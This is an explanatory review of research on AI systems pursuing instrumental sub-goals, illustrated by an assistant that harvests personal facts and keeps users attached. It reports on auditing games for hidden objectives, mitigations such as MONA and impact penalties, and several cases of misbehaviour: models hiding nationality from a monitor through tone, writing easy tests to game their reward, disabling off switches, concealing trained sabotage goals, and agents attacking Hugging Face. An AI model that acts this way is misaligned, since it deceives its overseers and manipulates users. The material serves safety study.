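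Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model shows instrumental behaviour. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short endings to every scenario. One encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and the other demanded openness and acceptance of human control. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model showed instrumental behaviour in 81.69% of its replies with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. These percentages correspond to 58 and 2 replies out of 71, although the paper describes 76 scenarios. Both endings push the model in some direction, so the comparison doesn't show how often it would behave this way under instructions that leave the matter open.

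### Does reinforcement learning strengthen the tendency?

The critics of the DeepMind study predicted that further training would strengthen instrumental reasoning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) checked a version of this prediction with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model learned first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from preferences between pairs of replies, and finally from reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

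The researchers ran InstrumentalEval on sixteen of these copies:

| Point in training | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour, out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
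| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline. The early rise under reinforcement learning is doubtful, because most of the increase had already happened during preference training. The rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, so the peak between them could easily be noise.

The later decline is more convincing. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, the model stopped showing instrumental behaviour in 13 scenarios and started in only 3. A simple test on these 16 scenarios gives a p-value of about 0.02. The paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for its two tests of the decline, but the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. It looks like one set of figures wasn't updated, and the difference doesn't change the conclusion.

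How instrumental a reply is rated depends a good deal on which model judges it. GPT-4o scored the replies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with it on 69% of them on average. Agreement was lowest at step 200 (55%), which is another reason to be cautious about the peak. It was highest for the final model (88%), but judges agree more easily when nearly every reply is harmless.

The experiment also cut off replies at 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words, and this model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the later copies reasoned for longer, more of their replies would have been cut off before they reached a plan, and the rate would have fallen even if the model's inclinations had not changed.

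The main analysis covers one small model. A preliminary check of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family found a similar drop, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, but didn't look at the stages between. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers to maths and coding problems give a model little reason to seek resources or protect itself. The study didn't test training on long tasks, which the critics' prediction was about. In that kind of training, staying switched on and gathering information could help a model earn its reward.

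## How to tell whether a system is pursuing a sub-goal

Suppose the assistant keeps asking the user personal questions, such as how she slept and whether she had dinner alone. The company may have told it to ask. Training may have rewarded replies with personal questions, which left the assistant with a habit of asking them. The assistant may ask because the answers help it achieve another goal, which would make getting them a sub-goal. Or it may value the answers for their own sake, as a final goal.

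All of these can produce the same transcript. They differ in what should happen when a tester changes something:

| Why the assistant asks | The tester deletes the instruction to ask | The answers become useless | The assistant gets a different goal | The user won't answer, but her diary is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Stops | Continues | Continues | Leaves the diary alone |
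| Habit | Continues | Continues | Continues | Leaves the diary alone |
| Sub-goal | Continues | Stops | Asks about other things | May read the diary |
| Final goal | Continues | Continues | Continues | May read the diary |

The tester could make the answers useless by putting a complete record of the user's evenings in the assistant's files. She could also change the goal by having the assistant help with a tax return. If the assistant had been asking about sleep because the answers were useful, it should now ask about income instead. The diary test distinguishes a habit from a final goal, which give the same results in the other three tests.

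In some experiments described earlier, agents took permitted shortcuts far more often when the shortcuts were useful, which looks like pursuit of a sub-goal. The maze agent that kept collecting keys it couldn't use looks more like it was following a habit or pursuing a final goal.

Real results will often be less clear. An assistant may ask questions partly from habit and partly because the answers help, so making the answers useless only halves the number of questions. It may also fail to notice that the record is already in its files and keep asking for it, which makes a sub-goal look like a habit.

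*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates tests of this kind. The system samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and tries to explain it. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, samples the model again and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, the proposed explanation for a coding error was that the parameter names had misled the model. This is easy to check, because if the explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

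Samples of 30 reveal only large effects. If the assistant asks a personal question in about half its replies, a difference of less than roughly 25 percentage points between two samples could easily be chance. Editing the prompt also doesn't undo training, so it can show that a behaviour doesn't depend on an instruction, but not which reward produced it.

### Drawing the assistant's incentives

Developers can work out which sub-goals an objective might encourage before they run any tests. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams. One node in such a diagram is the agent's decision, and at least one other is its utility, which the agent tries to maximise. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses, and the other arrows show which things directly affect others.

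In the diagram, the assistant's decision is tonight's reply, and its utility depends on how well the user sleeps from tomorrow on. The method handles one decision at a time, so we assume that tomorrow's advice follows a fixed rule.

```
what suits her  → her message tonight → TONIGHT'S REPLY
what suits her  → her old diary
what suits her  → notes
what suits her  → her sleep

TONIGHT'S REPLY → notes        → tomorrow's advice
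TONIGHT'S REPLY → return visit → tomorrow's advice
TONIGHT'S REPLY → company's server log

tomorrow's advice → her sleep → UTILITY
```

The criterion for value of information applies to facts that the decision can't affect, such as the contents of her old diary. The tester adds an arrow from the diary to tonight's reply, as if the assistant could read it. The diary can be worth reading only if it still carries information about the utility once the assistant has taken into account its reply and everything else it observes. In symbols, the assistant can ignore a fact *X* if

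*X* ⊥ *U* | *O*, *D*.

Here *D* is the decision, *U* is the utility that the decision can affect, and *O* is everything else the agent observes. The symbol ⊥ means no open path connects *X* and *U*. A path may run against the arrows, and it closes if it passes through a node the agent already knows. The exception is a node where two arrows meet head to head, which closes the path unless the agent knows that node or one of its effects.

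The diary reflects what suits her, and what suits her affects her sleep, so the path is open and the diary can have value. If the assistant already knew what suits her, that knowledge would close the path and the diary would be useless. Her sister's name has no arrows here, so it has no value in either case.

This criterion doesn't cover the answers to tonight's questions, because the assistant obtains them through its own decision. For such cases, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has over a variable if influencing that variable is a way of influencing the agent's utility. The criterion for this incentive is a directed path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

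The notes and the return visit are both on such a path, so data collection and user retention could both be sub-goals here. The server log doesn't affect her sleep, so the assistant has no incentive to fill it, even though every reply adds to it.

Under the exact definition, a system has an incentive to control a variable if its decision can change the expected utility through that variable alone. Suppose the assistant's best reply includes a question, and having the answer in its notes makes tomorrow's advice worth 10. If everything else stayed the same but the notes were as they would have been after a plain goodnight, the assistant would fall back on the compromise tomorrow, worth 6. The expected utility changes, so the assistant has an incentive to control the notes.

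The diagram also predicts how sub-goals change with the objective. If the utility depended on whether she returns tomorrow instead of on her sleep, the assistant would still have an incentive to bring her back, but no incentive to fill the notes, because in this diagram the notes affect only what happens after she returns.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no criterion based on the diagram alone can improve on these two. For each criterion, some choice of numbers creates the incentive if and only if the diagram meets the criterion. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. For example, if the user would sleep just as well without tomorrow's advice, the path is still there, but the assistant gains nothing by bringing her back.

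The diagram's utility must be whatever the system actually pursues. A developer who copies it from the directive may get it wrong, and even the reward used in training may not capture everything the system is selected for. Krueger and colleagues' news recommender learned only from its immediate accuracy, so a diagram of that learning process would have no path through tomorrow's users. But the extra layer of selection kept whichever copies had acquired users who were easier to predict, and the diagram would omit that influence.

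### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

When nobody knows what a system pursues, researchers can propose a goal and measure how well it predicts what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base such a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that describing a system as having goals is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, and it takes three steps:

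1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function the system might be maximising.
2. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals.
3. Take the policy from this set that best predicts the actual behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

For a single decision, the score is

average log-probability of the actual choices − log(1 / number of options).

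In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, equally often. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

The same calculation works for the assistant. Suppose it already has the user's sleep record on half of evenings, and the proposed goal is to find out how she slept without asking needlessly. The assistant scores +1 if it asks when the record is missing or doesn't ask when it has the record, and −1 otherwise.

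| Assistant | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks every evening | 0 |
| Makes the right choice 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always makes the right choice | 0.69 |

An assistant that asks only out of habit gets no credit for pursuing the information, even though it asks more often than the others. An assistant that always made the wrong choice would also score 0.69, because the measure depends on how predictable the choices are, regardless of whether they are right or wrong.

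The score depends heavily on the goal the tester proposes. If the tester had proposed "ask as many questions as possible", the assistant that asks every evening would have scored 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for some goal defined over its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If the system pursues something the tester didn't think to measure, the score may be misleadingly low.

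Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence that a system was pursuing it. In a small simulated grid with a cliff, an agent's score for pursuing the true reward fell as the researchers enlarged the goal area, because more policies did well. Similarly, if most users would come back tomorrow anyway, their return is weak evidence that the assistant was trying to bring them back.

Observation alone may not distinguish a sub-goal from a final goal. According to one of the theorems, if a set of intermediate variables accounts for the whole connection between a system's decisions and its target, the system scores at least as high for pursuing those variables as for pursuing the target. If a system's questions affected her sleep only through the notes, it would score at least as high for filling the notes as for helping her sleep. To tell the two apart, the tester has to break the link between them,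 for example by making the notes useless.

So far MacDermott and colleagues have tried the measure only in small simulations. The tester must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the computation may be impractical for large systems. The measure also covers only behaviour in the situations the tester included.

Language models are also difficult to assess because a system may pursue a goal but be bad at achieving it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully models use their abilities on tasks that require several of them together. Most models were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Arghal and colleagues, whose grid agent picked up useless keys, likewise warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. They supplemented their behavioural tests with probes, which try to extract information about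 the goal from the model's activations (its internal numerical values) before and after it reasons.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another team tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to exploit errors in its reward and conceal that it was doing so. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

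People can't play the same game twice without knowing the answer, so Anthropic researchers replaced them with an AI agent. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, they report that it solved Marks's game in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and a search through its training data were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

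Access to the training data may not always help, because an unwanted goal may not come from any identifiable examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that doesn't require that access. One copy of a model turns activations into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the explanation. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic tested the tool on a model with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with the tool found the motivation 12–15% of the time, while auditors with other internal tools found it less than 3% of the time. The explanations can be wrong, and sometimes include details that aren't in the text the model was reading.

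Tools that read a model's activations do less well at identifying what caused a particular behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it had access to any of three such tools, including a natural-language autoencoder. The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools might help more with complicated ones, but for now these results are a good reason to treat the tools' causal claims as only suggestive.

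### Finding a model that wants attachment

AuditBench is closer to the subject of user retention. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit it. In one behaviour, "Emotional Bond", the model secretly aims for the user to become attached to it. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model within a limited amount of text and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

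| The investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies begun for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the activations meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these set-ups did no better than chat. The change meant to increase honesty made the investigation less effective because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those false leads.

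The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it ranged from 51.3% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour to 22.2% for models trained on examples and then given stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these a naturally arising sub-goal would resemble.

The investigator reliably found Emotional Bond through ordinary chat, because the behaviour showed up in ordinary replies. It rarely found a model's habit of giving nothing but praise to anyone from Anthropic, because that behaviour appeared only with those people. When the tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. An assistant that tries to keep every user attached is therefore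 probably easy to catch, but one that does this only with its most dependent users, like the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval, would be much harder to find.

A confession is limited evidence of a sub-goal, because a model may confess to a goal it doesn't have. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed a Llama model with no implanted goal to name one, and it often invented a goal such as maximising user engagement. In 9% of its answers, the invented goal matched the description of Emotional Bond closely enough to count as a confession. An auditor who gets such an answer should therefore check whether the system gives it more often than an ordinary model does.

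AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on five models, two of them harmless and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor had about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent and two hours to study them, and classified all five models correctly. Only one saboteur was evident from the agent's own report and average scores. The auditor found evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the most worrying scores. Average scores could also hide a few conversations in which an assistant begs a user to stay.

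Outsiders may not have the access these methods need. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that external auditors generally had only black-box access before a model's release, so they could send text and read the output. With that access, they could have used the best tools in AuditBench, but only if the company also let them write the start of the model's reply or write text outside the usual chat format.

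### Behaviour in tests and stated reasons

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic's autoencoder explanations suggested that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never said so. On a set of standard coding problems the figure was 26%, against less than 1% in real conversations. The explanations can be wrong, but the gap is large. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to notice tests or hide their aims, so their success in catching them doesn't show that an audit would catch a model that did.

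Written reasoning has a similar limit. Some of Treutlein's saboteurs wrote out their hidden goal, which made the auditor's job much easier. But in April 2025 Anthropic reported that the written reasoning of reasoning models doesn't always accurately reflect what led to their answers. If the assistant writes "I should ask about her sleep so that I can advise her better", the tester still has to check whether it stops asking once it has the answer.

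### Comparing versions in real use

Product data avoids the problem of artificial tests, since it comes from real conversations. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant and count how many personal facts each version requests per completed task. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
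| Tasks completed | 800 | 810 |
| Personal facts requested | 1,600 | 4,050 |
| Facts requested per completed task | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Version B requested 2,450 more facts and completed ten more tasks, or 245 more facts for each extra task. That looks excessive, but the company should also check whether the facts improved later conversations. A version that asks for many facts in the first week and few afterwards may be reasonable.

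For user retention, the company could count the messages that follow the point at which the user's need has been met, and check whether the assistant prompted them. This would catch the "one more thing" reply to a goodbye. The measure suits tasks with a clear end, such as a booking. If the user wanted companionship, nobody can say when her need has been met, so the measure becomes vague, like the directive to "help people live better".

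Neither count identifies the cause, but a company can look for it by comparing versions of the assistant that differ in only one respect. If removing a line from the company's instructions stops the extra questions, the instructions were the source. If only a change in the training reward stops them, a learned habit or final goal is more likely. The company could also turn off the assistant's notes and tell the assistant that they are off. An assistant that asks questions in order to give better advice later should then ask fewer, while one that asks out of habit should continue as before.

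Companies don't seem to have published such comparisons for their assistants. Outsiders can compare public releases, but the instructions, training and memory features may all have changed at once.

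## Limiting what the system optimises

If tests show that an assistant collects facts it doesn't need, its developers can forbid that one behaviour. They can also change what the assistant optimises, so that it has less reason to collect facts or hold on to users. Most methods for doing this make the assistant less useful in some way.

### A task with an end

The simplest change is to replace the directive with a task. "Help people live better" could become:

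> Until 1 December, help the user keep to the bedtime she has chosen. If she wants to keep talking past it, remind her once, then do as she wishes. If she or the company tells you to stop, do so, even if the task is unfinished.

This version has a stopping point and ranks the user's wishes, her sleep and the company's orders. DeepMind's shutdown experiment suggested that such a ranking matters.

An end date doesn't limit how hard the system tries before that date. Turner retells a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, in which an AI system turns the whole Earth into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. The task ends once the conjecture is proved, but more computers always make success a little more likely. Similarly, if the user already has a 97% chance of keeping her bedtime, the system might raise that chance to 98% by reading her calendar.

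The task could instead set a threshold, such as five nights out of seven. But a threshold allows any plan that meets it, including extreme ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2015) mentions the standard objection that an agent that aims only for "good enough" might still build a second agent that maximises, because maximising is a very effective way to meet a threshold.

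Developers could also list the things the assistant mustn't do, but the list would never be complete. Every action has many effects, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) calls it impractical to penalise all the bad ones explicitly. If the developers forbid the assistant to read the user's diary, calendar and contact list, for example, it could still write to her sister for information about her.

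A list of what is allowed works better here than a list of what is forbidden. "Use only what she tells you in this conversation" rules out sources that nobody thought of, but it also rules out the sleep tracker she would happily have shared and anything she said yesterday.

A bounded task also leaves out everything else she might need. If she later loses her job, an assistant whose only task is managing bedtimes has no reason to help, so somebody has to write a new task. People write vague directives partly to avoid this work.

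### Asking what the directive means

A developer can keep the vague directive and have the assistant ask about it. Earlier calculations weighed a question against the benefit on a single evening, but one answer can be useful on many evenings. Asking is worthwhile if

(gain per use) × (number of uses) > cost of the question.

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure which reading of "live better" the user prefers, so that being certain would add 1 unit of value per evening, while asking would annoy her by 3 units. The assistant shouldn't ask if the answer will apply to only one evening. If the answer will hold for a month, it is worth 30 units, and the assistant should ask straight away.

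The assistant still has to keep the answer, or it will face the same question the next night. But asking can greatly reduce how much data it needs to keep. One stored sentence ("she would rather sleep than talk") can replace a month of messages that the assistant would otherwise have needed to infer the same thing.

There is some evidence, from the small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, that agents take forbidden shortcuts less often when they can finish by reporting the obstacle. However, those agents were reporting a problem rather than asking what their instructions meant.

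Getting a model to ask clarifying questions can also go wrong, as with Gopher's needless "What's 6?" and the teaching model that pushed its student into a category. Questions usually get replies, so a company that rewards messages will reward questions whether or not they clarify anything. Developers could limit the assistant to one clarifying question an evening, or count a question as useful only if different answers would have led to different advice.

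Asking doesn't help if the user herself hasn't decided between comfort and change, and her answer tonight may simply reflect how tired she is.

### Approving one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected reward from all later steps.

The second term is what gives an assistant a reason to bring its user back. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove it. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", and it trains the agent to maximise

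*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must judge the action without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In the return-visit example, an assistant that counted all future visits chose the half-hour compromise, worth 6 a visit, over the early goodnight, worth 10. Under MONA, the assistant compares 10 with 6 and adds the overseer's approval, so it chooses the compromise only if the overseer rates its future benefits more than 4 points higher than the early goodnight's.

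Data collection works the same way. An overseer who sees why a note about the user's bedtime will help tomorrow can approve of writing it. An assistant trained on this approval would have no incentive to copy the user's whole message history unless the overseer could see a use for that too.

Farquhar and colleagues use an incentive diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the approval, for instance by making a poor action look good.

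They tested the method on three tasks, giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards:

- **Writing code.** A model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training the model learned to write very easy tests, so its measured reward was high while its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.
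- **Judging loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the basis of the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow was right only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
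- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The loan result bears on proposals to deal with unwanted sub-goals by penalising them. A monitor was already penalising any mention of nationality, and the ordinary model avoided the penalty while still conveying the information. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the nationality in its tone. They suspect it tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

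These are small, artificial tests. Each language-model task had only two steps, and the researchers told the coding model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

MONA stops working if the approval depends on real results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back, because the summary could influence the copy. A company could easily make the same mistake by basing its approval scores on which replies came before return visits, which would restore the distant reward. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with short-sighted learners suggest that choosing between versions of the assistant by their monthly figures would also restore it.

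MONA also does not prevent a single bad action that earns a high reward. If the overseer likes flattery, the assistant will learn to flatter. A clingy goodbye takes only one reply, so MONA prevents it only if the overseer disapproves of it.

MONA also rules out good plans that nobody would have recognised in time. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the program AlphaGo made in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because the possible harm from those systems was limited. Eighteen months later, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, and developers may reasonably weigh the risks differently now.

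### Removing the reward for changing the user

MONA removes all incentives to act for the sake of later reward, but a developer might want to remove only the incentive to change what the user wants. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately, as with a person's preferences or political beliefs.

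The agent then scores each action *a* by

the reward expected after *a*, if the delicate part *Z* were as it would have been after a default action.

Suppose the assistant's reward is the user's ratings for tonight and tomorrow. If it keeps her company for an hour, she will rate tonight a 5, but she will also become more attached to the assistant and so rate tomorrow a 9. If it says goodnight early, she will rate tonight a 6, and because her tastes won't have changed, she will rate tomorrow a 5.

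| Tonight's action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of company | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Early goodnight | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

The path-specific score calculates tomorrow's rating as if the user's tastes were what they would have been had the assistant said goodnight early. This removes the extra 4 points that came from her attachment, so the assistant says goodnight.

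Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while one that scores its actions as if the person stayed on the path takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, this second agent takes the short way, because it still responds to what has actually happened.

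They also used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, whose users' tastes shift towards what it shows them. When preferences were marked as delicate, users' tastes drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

Loyalty changed as fast as before, which was deliberate because the researchers assumed that a recommender may build loyalty by giving good service. The method therefore does not limit user retention unless someone decides that it is delicate too. If a company did mark return visits as delicate, the assistant would gain nothing by bringing users back, even through good service.

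Removing the incentive didn't stop the drift completely. Even random recommendations changed tastes a little in this simulation, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed people the same topics more often. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The researchers say stability is hard to prove. For example, an assistant that gave good advice every night might leave the user dependent on it without aiming to.

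Someone also has to estimate what the user would have been like otherwise. Experiments can't generally determine this beyond a single step without further assumptions. The researchers suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how preferences normally change, or assuming that preferences stay as they are. All three are easier to apply to ten types of simulated reader than to a person who talks to an assistant every night.

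### Penalising changes in what the system can do

For path-specific objectives, someone has to say what is delicate. Attainable utility preservation tries to avoid this by penalising any large change in what the agent is able to do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and define its reward as

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

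*R* is the ordinary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Here is an invented example with three auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67, the default in their experiments:

| Action | Ability to pursue goals 1, 2 and 3 | Total change | Penalty |
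|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the user's contact list | 6, 5, 10 | 6 | 0.27 |
| Delete the assistant's notes | 2, 5, 2 | 6 | 0.27 |

The assistant now benefits from copying the list only if doing so raises the ordinary reward by more than 0.27. It can still take options that it needs for its task, but it is penalised for collecting them just in case.

Penalising an agent for becoming more capable discourages it from disabling its off switch. If someone will switch the agent off unless it intervenes, disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty only on losses of ability would allow this.

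The penalty on losses gives the assistant a reason not to delete notes it already has. The company can reverse this by having the servers delete old notes automatically. Doing nothing then leaves the assistant with abilities of 2, 5 and 2, so saving the notes is a change of 6 from a total of 9, with a penalty of 0.45.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each of them, an agent could have a different side effect:

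- pushing a crate into a corner for good;
- bumping into a person;
- disabling an off switch;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to be destroyed;
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Crate, person, off switch |
| Full method | None |
| Penalty only for losing abilities | Off switch |
| Comparison with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
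| Comparison with never having acted | Vase |

The last agent collected its reward for saving the vase and then put it back on the belt, because it was penalised for differences from the world in which it had never acted, where the vase broke. The full method avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and it also looks several steps ahead. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. An agent that did nothing for one step could still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty for disabling it was tiny.

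Their 2020 paper tried the method on SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die on a grid. An agent earned reward for adding or removing certain cells and could damage fragile green patterns on the way. A single auxiliary goal, which the agent learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce the damage:

| Task | Damage, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
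|---|---|---|
| Add cells | 28% | Higher |
| Add cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Add cells, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty didn't always reduce performance, perhaps because it also helped the agent learn. Turner and colleagues caution that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning.

Too strong a penalty stops the agent from doing its task. In the grid worlds, finishing the task ended the game and left the agent unable to do anything else, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough λ stopped moving altogether.

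*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee presumably covers only outcomes that someone can recognise as undesirable, so an assistant that slowly made its user more dependent on it might never trigger an adjustment.

"Doing nothing" is also harder to define for a conversation than for a robot. If the user says she feels desperate, silence is hardly neutral. Turner states in his dissertation that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power.

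### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a different way to avoid extreme plans. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what a person might do in the same situation. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, with each action's chance of being picked proportional to its probability in the original distribution.

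If an ordinary person would take action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability of at most

*D*(*a*) / *q*.

With *q* = 0.05, the quantilizer discards the lowest-scoring 95% of ordinary behaviour and makes the rest 20 times as likely. Suppose that in 1 conversation out of 10,000, a human counsellor begs the client to stay. Even if begging scores highly on predicted return visits, the quantilizer begs in at most 20 conversations out of 10,000. A system that always chose the top-scoring reply might beg every time.

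The same limit applies to expected harm. As MIRI reports, Taylor shows that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most a hundred times.

The system can still be quite useful under this limit. If the values of ordinary replies are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a typical reply is worth 5 and the best 5% average 9.75. The loss is greater if the best replies are very rare, because the quantilizer will seldom pick them.

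The limit depends on what counts as ordinary. If 5% or more of ordinary replies are clingy, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 could give a clingy reply every time and stay within the limit. Logs from the clingiest companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit would therefore be a bad baseline, as would records from an office where staff routinely copy customer data if the aim were to limit data collection.

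The limit also applies to each decision separately. If the assistant faces one such choice every evening, with a real risk of 1 in 500 each time, the chance that it begs at least once in a year is about 52%. For the counsellors it would be 3.6%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps, on the assumption that the costs are independent.

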